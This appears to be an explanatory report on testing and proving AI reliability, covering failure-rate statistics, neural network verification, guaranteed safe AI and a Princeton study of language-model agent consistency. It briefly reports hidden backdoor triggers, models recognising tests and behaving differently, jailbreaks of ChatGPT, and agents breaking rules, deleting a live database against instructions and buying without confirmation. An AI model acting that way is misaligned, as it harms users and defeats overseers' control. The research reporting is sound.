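((*b* + *t*₀) ÷ (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

An observer with no previous knowledge can set *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which reduces the formula to *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even odds of running for a billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

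A strong prior reduces the amount of testing needed. With *a* = 1, the probability that the braking system's failure rate is below its target of 10⁻⁷ an hour is 1 − e^(−10⁻⁷ × (*b* + *t*₀)). This reaches 95% when *b* + *t*₀ is 30 million hours. If an earlier version justified setting *b* to 20 million hours, the developers would need only 10 million more hours of testing.

The credit is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has worked on all *n* earlier products, and we start from ignorance, the probability that it works next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore still leave an 8% chance of failure. They also show that someone who wants a median of a million hours before the first failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million from the start. For the highest targets, nearly all the confidence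 comes from the prior, which is hard to support with evidence. For modest targets, using a prior is a sensible way to avoid throwing away relevant tests.

### Dividing the inputs into situations

A single failure rate also hides where the failures occur. Engineers can instead divide the operational design domain into cells, such as "rain at night", and estimate a failure probability *p*ᵢ for each. They then weight each cell by *w*ᵢ, its share of real use:

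P(failure) = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

If a taxi company moves to a rainier city, it can keep its estimate of the failure probability in each situation and change only the weights for how often each situation occurs, provided rain in the new city is similar to rain in the old one. Dividing the tests by situation doesn't reduce the number needed, however. With eight situations, showing separately that each has a failure probability below one in a million takes 3 million failure-free tests per situation, or 24 million in total.

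*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines cells with Bayesian updating. It is meant for components running in "shadow mode", where they process live data but don't control anything. For each situation, CUBICS counts successes and failures and reports how much uncertainty remains. When the situation itself is uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible situations. If a failure occurs when the estimated probability is 80% for rain and 20% for dry weather, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count.

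Herd and colleagues first simulated a component with a known failure rate in each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 cycles, their method's estimates had converged on the true rates, with wider uncertainty for rare situations. This was an easy test because the simulation always supplied the current situation to the method and kept each failure rate constant.

They then tested a version of the YOLO object detector on street photographs from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549.

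| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The pooled figure doesn't show the problem in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations using their weights, they got the same 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The pooled calculation understates the uncertainty because it ignores how little evidence there is for rare situations.

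The estimates for those situations depend partly on the prior. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moved the fog estimate from 22% to 28% but barely changed the clear-day estimate. Errors in identifying the situation also affect the estimates. When the researchers deliberately credited clear-day results to fog, the fog estimate rose noticeably. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a reason to test more or restrict use, but the 22 fog observations are stronger evidence against the detector than that suggests. If the observations were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65% would find five or fewer people in less than one in 10,000 such sets of 22.

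The nearly 25,000 people in the test set probably weren't independent samples, which weakens the whole experiment. They appeared in only 10,000 photographs, so many of them shared a photograph and its lighting. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, and that the method treats a missed distant figure like a missed pedestrian in front of the car. The method also gives old evidence the same weight as new, so its estimates can be too certain after the component's performance changes. With dozens of conditions to combine, most combinations would have almost no test data, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody listed. CUBICS is a better way to record what testers know about each situation, but it doesn't make a one-in-a-million claim practical to test.

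### Whether fleet data and simulation can fill the gap

Waymo's record is the strongest argument for fleet data. It comes from real streets, so nobody has to guess the operational profile of the places where the cars already drive, and outsiders have partly checked it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The rate for all crashes was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin.

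Waymo's record is evidence mainly about pre-mapped urban roads, where its cars drive (Quartz, 2026). Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the five areas get practically no snow and that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as time of day. Waymo also has to estimate the human crash rate, including a correction for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. The mileage goes back to 2019, so older software presumably drove some of it.

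Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a good objection to the claim that the software drives better than a person, but not to the claim that replacing the average car with a Waymo would reduce injuries. The institute's president, David Harkey, worries that the current crash reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

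Fleet data also arrive too late to justify a company's first driverless trip, and the public bears the risk while the data accumulate. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, staged scenarios and limited pilot schemes, under regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. They still expect some uncertainty to remain.

Simulation lets developers test pedestrian encounters without driving the miles between them. If each simulated encounter lasts ten seconds, 3 million of them take less than a year on one computer running at normal speed, or a working day on 1,000 computers. Developers can also repeat situations that are too dangerous to stage. But the real failure rate may differ from the rate in the simulator. Suppose developers are 99% sure that their simulator includes everything that could make the detector fail, and that if it doesn't, the real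 miss rate could be one in 1,000. Their doubt about the simulator then contributes 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, which is ten times the allowance. Passing more simulated tests doesn't reduce this doubt, so developers also need tests with real encounters.

Disproving a reliability claim with a simulator is much easier than proving one. A realistic failure is a good reason to delay a release, but a million successes support a claim only as strong as the evidence that the simulator is accurate. Fleet data can support a numerical claim, but only for outcomes at least as common as injuries and for conditions like those the fleet has driven in.

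Littlewood and Strigini suggest requiring less reliability from the software instead. They cite draft British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant would have to provide any further protection needed. A developer can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 representative tests, which is a lot of work but possible.

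## Mathematical proof that a neural network meets a specification

However many tests a component passes, they cover only the inputs somebody tried. A proof can cover every input in a region at once. The task is usually set out like this. Given a network *f*, an input region *X* and a condition *P* on the output, prove that:

*P*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which no input in *X* may lead to an unsafe output. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in *X* that violates it) or stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

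Most research concerns local robustness. For a photograph that the network correctly labels "pedestrian", *X* contains every picture whose colour values all lie within a small distance ε of the original's, and *P* requires the label to stay the same. If ε is 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so it has at most five possible settings. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so *X* can contain up to 5^3,072 pictures. That number has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody could test every picture.

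### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. Here is an invented network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, *z*), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the distance between the two inputs, which is at most 1.

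Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The two units can never both equal 1, because whenever one is positive the other is zero. Interval arithmetic does not capture this because it keeps only the range of each unit.

Splitting the region in half repairs this:

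| Values of x₁ | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no split) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two halves cover the whole region, so y never exceeds 1.5. Cutting the range of x₁ into *n* equal pieces gives an upper limit of 1 + 1/*n*. Proving that y stays below 1.1 therefore takes more than ten pieces, and no number of pieces proves the exact limit of 1. Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of 3,072 gives 2^3,072.

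### Exact methods and the aircraft networks

A verifier can instead split the problem into cases by whether each hidden unit is on or off. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero and y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases y ≤ 1, so checking these two cases proves the exact limit. The same approach works for any ReLU network, because fixing every unit as on or off reduces the network to a linear formula, and standard linear programming can find its maximum.

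Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with every unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an algorithm that made exact verification practical for some small networks. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The algorithm lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it goes. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it often doesn't need to split a unit into its on and off cases.

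Katz and colleagues tried to prove properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, six hidden layers of 50 units, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. One property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

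Today's best verifiers use branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole region and, if those don't settle the property, split the region or a hidden unit and calculate new bounds for each part. They stop when they have proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Better bounds mean fewer splits, so the leading tools bound each unit with a linear formula in the inputs rather than a fixed number. In the invented network, max(0, *z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2 when *z* is between −1 and 1. This gives:

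h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding the two cancels the inputs and leaves y ≤ 1, which is the exact limit, without any splitting. In larger networks, the linear bounds are usually loose enough that the verifier still has to split.

### What verifiers can solve

The annual contest VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main part of the contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 tools and 24 benchmarks a year later. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

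| Benchmark | Learned numbers per network | Inputs | Time limit per question | Share solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% (see below) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

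Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, many in a couple of seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the method is also good at finding faults.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main contest, or 94%. Nearly a third of those questions concerned the tiny sentence classifiers, and it solved 91% of the rest. It solved only 63% of the questions about a new set of image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier, although these questions were deliberately chosen to include some it had already failed to solve.

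A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many learned numbers as the vision transformers, yet it was easier to verify, perhaps because some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The contest's versions were deliberately shallow and narrow, and the benchmark's organisers had removed the easiest questions. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. That result deserves little weight, because the benchmark contains hardly any questions with known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere.

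Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by having an AI model write the code. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make trust in a result depend much less on who or what wrote the verifier.

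### Randomized smoothing

Another approach relies on sampling instead of analysing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed version of any classifier *f*. To label an image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs *f* on each and returns the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the leading label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label can't change unless somebody moves the image by at least:

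R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, and F is the inverse normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, F(0.99) is about 2.33 and F(0.01) is about −2.33. The formula works because moving the image a distance *d* lowers F(pA) by at most *d*/*s* and raises F(pB) by at most the same amount, and the leading label stays ahead as long as F(pA) is greater than F(pB).

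With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 allows one colour value to go from its minimum to its maximum. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each value can change by only about three-quarters of a step on the 0-to-255 scale.

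Nobody knows pA exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. The failure-free rule for reliability tests also applies here, so if 299 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. A million copies with the same label would support a radius of about 2.26, which is roughly double the radius from 299 copies but takes over 3,000 times as much computing.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies that version and then ships *f* to save computing time has no guarantee. And a certificate doesn't mean that the label is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions in which the smoothed classifier reliably gives the wrong answer.

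Smoothing works on large networks because it treats *f* as a black box. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, against any change smaller than 0.5. No other certified method was feasible on ImageNet at the time. The noise they used protects only round regions, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to cover other shapes.

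### What a proof leaves open

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, and the properties verifiers can handle are often far from what users care about. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls them "properties" rather than "specifications". Tools solved 99% of the questions in one VNN-COMP benchmark about shifts in the position of a robot's camera, but the shifts it covers are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera will certainly move further than that.

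Each local robustness proof also covers only the surroundings of one picture, and a car will mostly see pictures that aren't in any test set. Developers can report the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under small changes. Ladner and colleagues give 66% for one of the best classifiers designed for this purpose when each colour value may change by up to two steps, and 35% for another when it may change by up to eight. These results depend on the mix of pictures in the test set.

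A proof about a network's mathematics may also not hold for the software that runs it. Verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs. VNN-COMP's organisers had to specify the exact software version used to check counterexamples, and they accept that an input very close to the limit may pass on one system and fail on another.

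*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) concludes that existing network verifiers can't rule out faults in the software. It proposes verifying the program code itself, including rounding, and provides 912 test cases with networks of up to 170,000 learned numbers. Many products also store a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory, which changes its outputs slightly. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates limits on that change for the ACAS Xu networks. With such a limit, engineers can prove a slightly stricter property than they need, so that the required property still holds despite the error.

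### Scaling to language models

The largest gap is between the networks that verifiers can handle and today's language models. Some properties must hold for every possible prompt, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. It concludes that proofs are practical only for sets of prompts with a structure the verifier can exploit, such as those that follow a simple grammar.

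Analysing the model's internals has also achieved little so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified results for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million learned numbers, but they cover how attention behaves in its first two layers, not what the model writes. Bounds also tend to loosen with every layer, and again whenever a system feeds its output back in as input, as a language model does with each new word. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measured this in a much simpler setting. In ordinary eight-layer networks, the bounds became too wide to prove anything useful, with a median size that passed a million after 11 steps and 10^37 after 30.

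Some of the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that reads the list. The design is still sensible because a small verified filter can sit in front of a large unverified model, but the filter's guarantee depends on the language model turning sentences into suitable numbers.

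*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast, in which verifying individual properties becomes feasible for models with billions of parameters. It also reports that most current methods of protecting language models, including the training companies use to make them behave well, have no provable guarantees.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees from single networks to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification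 according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Their main argument for proof is that tests are not reliable enough. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. An attacker can give a model a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare the present state of AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new American bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the figure below 0.4%.

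The obvious objection is that the main bottleneck is the world model and the specification, which a better verifier does not improve. If engineers had built a world model on the Uber software's assumptions about pedestrians away from a crosswalk, a verifier could have proved the car in Tempe safe, and the proof would have been correct. Writing the specification is no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise, and that written objectives for AI systems often differ substantially from what people intended.

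They respond that the world model can be deliberately pessimistic. For example, it doesn't have to predict what a pedestrian will do if it allows for everything a pedestrian could do. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each setting. Tests also rest on assumptions, but others can at least inspect the assumptions in a world model.

These replies are good for systems with a narrow job and well-understood physics, such as a braking system, although pessimistic assumptions can reduce performance. A car that allows for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment has to drive very slowly past every busy pavement. These replies are much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because most of its effects depend on what people do with its answers, and nobody has a mathematical model of that, even a pessimistic one.

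Most progress since 2024 has been in verification methods. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the weaker kind of guarantee, a reliable upper limit on how often a language model produces a rare, unsafe output. Such a limit would be more useful than an estimate, which is all most earlier work provides.

Language models have also become fairly good at writing conventional programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested this on 12,504 formal specifications. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for proofs. Each language had its own set of problems, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, was also involved in the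 benchmark project.

If a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a simple checker confirms the proof, nobody has to verify or trust the model itself. But the benchmark's specifications were all written in advance, and the approach works only for tasks that somebody can specify exactly. It could produce a proven controller for the brakes, but it couldn't do the same for pedestrian detection, because nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like.

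## How consistently language-model agents do what is specified

Developers learn how a large language model behaves mainly by running it, because nobody can yet prove much about what it will write. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which act through tools over several steps. For example, an airline's agent might look up a booking, check the refund policy and then issue a refund. Running the agent once on each of a set of tasks gives its average accuracy, but the airline also needs to know whether the agent would act the same way if given the same task again.

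### Why the same request can give different results

A language model usually chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

The variation comes mostly from rounding, which makes a total depend slightly on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) traces it to factors such as how many requests a server is processing at once and how its chips schedule the work. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. For an agent, one different word in a search query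 can bring up different pages and lead to a different answer.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can also vary in their output because their suppliers don't let users set the temperature, which may leave the choice of tokens partly random.

### What average accuracy hides

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. For example, on a set of ten tasks, one agent might have a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves the same nine and never solves the tenth.

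| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a task | 99.999% | 90% |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 59% | 90% |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@5 and pass^5. For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each of *T* tasks several times, work out the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average over the tasks:

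*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. Agent B scores 1 on every task, including the one it always fails.

Agent A is the better choice if somebody can easily check each result, because it will almost certainly succeed within five attempts. If nobody checks the results, Agent B is better, because its owner can learn which task it fails and give that task to a person. A consistency score means little without an accuracy score, because an agent that fails every task also gets a consistency score of 1.

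### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a database while talking to a simulated customer, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key.

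The study divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
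| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities, divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with data and tool formats changed |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with the request reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
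| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity when the agent breaks a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

According to the paper, the researchers ran each task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. They then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword each request in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. To change the environment, they renamed data fields and switched date and time formats. They also simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.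 GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the airline's rule against opening an account without verifying the customer's identity.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The overall score doesn't measure reliability as engineers define it, which is the probability of performing to specification. Rabanser and colleagues say nobody can calculate that probability for agents yet, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure, and the tasks and conditions agents will meet are open-ended.

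### What improved and what didn't

The headline finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's results pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover an early model and two recent ones:

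| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

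Outcome consistency rose very little. The published figures fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results match and 1/9 if they don't. The scores in the table would then mean that 7, 6 and 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single task, which could easily be due to chance.

A customer would still notice a large improvement. On the same reading of the figures, GPT-5.5 passed every run on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. Outcome consistency doesn't capture this gain because it scores always failing a task the same as always passing it. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is partly a result of this choice of metric.

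GAIA gives stronger evidence of inconsistency because it has many more tasks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 across the 15 agents. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, which, with five runs per task, means that two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. The least accurate agent, which got 12.9% of the questions right, tied for the highest outcome consistency because it nearly always failed. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, so consistency on one kind of task is a poor predictor of consistency on another.

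Agents repeated the types of action they took more consistently than the order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for types on GAIA and 0.53 for order, and every other agent showed the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues call this "what but not when" and suspect that unstable planning causes it. A varying order makes an agent harder to audit even when the answer is right. Resource use also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on this measure, which means that the standard deviation of its resource use was about half the mean. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

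Calibration improved noticeably. On the airline tasks, every agent in the study was overconfident, so the calibration gap equals average confidence minus accuracy. The figures in the table therefore imply average stated confidence of about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. The newer models were better calibrated because they succeeded more often, while their stated confidence was no lower.

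Users also can't rely on calibration to identify which answers to distrust. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. On GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 79.2%, had the worst discrimination, with a score of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. If a company's staff checked only this agent's low-confidence answers, they would miss many of its mistakes.

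Most agents coped well with simulated faults, but the test was fairly mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of faults survive all three attempts, so about 2% of all calls end in a lasting failure. Rewording the requests reduced accuracy more. Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost about a third of its normal accuracy when requests contained typos and abbreviations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks were less affected because they allow only a narrow set of actions, whereas a misread GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search. Weak agents can also score well on this metric because it is relative to each agent's normal accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect score for rewording on the airline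 tasks by doing no worse than its usual 20.5%.

Rule-breaking fell from 64% of airline runs for Claude 3 Haiku to about 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. At least one of GPT-5.5's violations was rated high in severity, because its harm score of 0.40 means an average severity of 0.6, and an average above 0.5 requires at least one high rating. A language model judged severity, so some of these ratings may be wrong.

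Rabanser and colleagues cite two worse failures by agents in real use. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers argue that their metrics could have exposed these weaknesses before release. This is plausible, but they base the argument on incident reports and didn't run their tests on either product.

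### Whether better models make reliability testing redundant

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can pose different risks. If an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, engineers can investigate those tasks or keep the agent away from them. They can't do that if it fails on different tasks from run to run. A sceptic could argue that developers should still concentrate on capability and let reliability follow, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that harder benchmarks will probably keep them that way.

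The GAIA scores support this reply. One agent had 68.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.60. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain the difference in consistency.

Very high accuracy does guarantee high outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96, however its failures are distributed across tasks. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't limit the other risks in the same way. The agent may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently, and it may delete a database in one of the 1% of runs that fail.

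Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time wouldn't be much use, so Rabanser and colleagues let users reweight or drop metrics for each use. They also want the required reliability to rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code can tolerate a 10% failure rate, but nobody is there to catch the mistakes of an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

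### Time horizons at two success rates

An agent's apparent abilities depend heavily on the success rate a user demands. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a given level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five.

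METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% figure is a lower bound and the exact ratio is unknown. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to repeat a success, because both average over many tasks. An 80% success rate on three-hour tasks could mean that the model solves the same four-fifths of the tasks every time, or that it solves each task in four out of five attempts.

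Most businesses would want an unsupervised agent to succeed more than 80% of the time. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to agents' results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. For example, if an agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) were 16 hours and the curve kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. The real figure could be very different, because a few faulty tasks could distort an estimate at 99%.

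### Written specifications of behaviour

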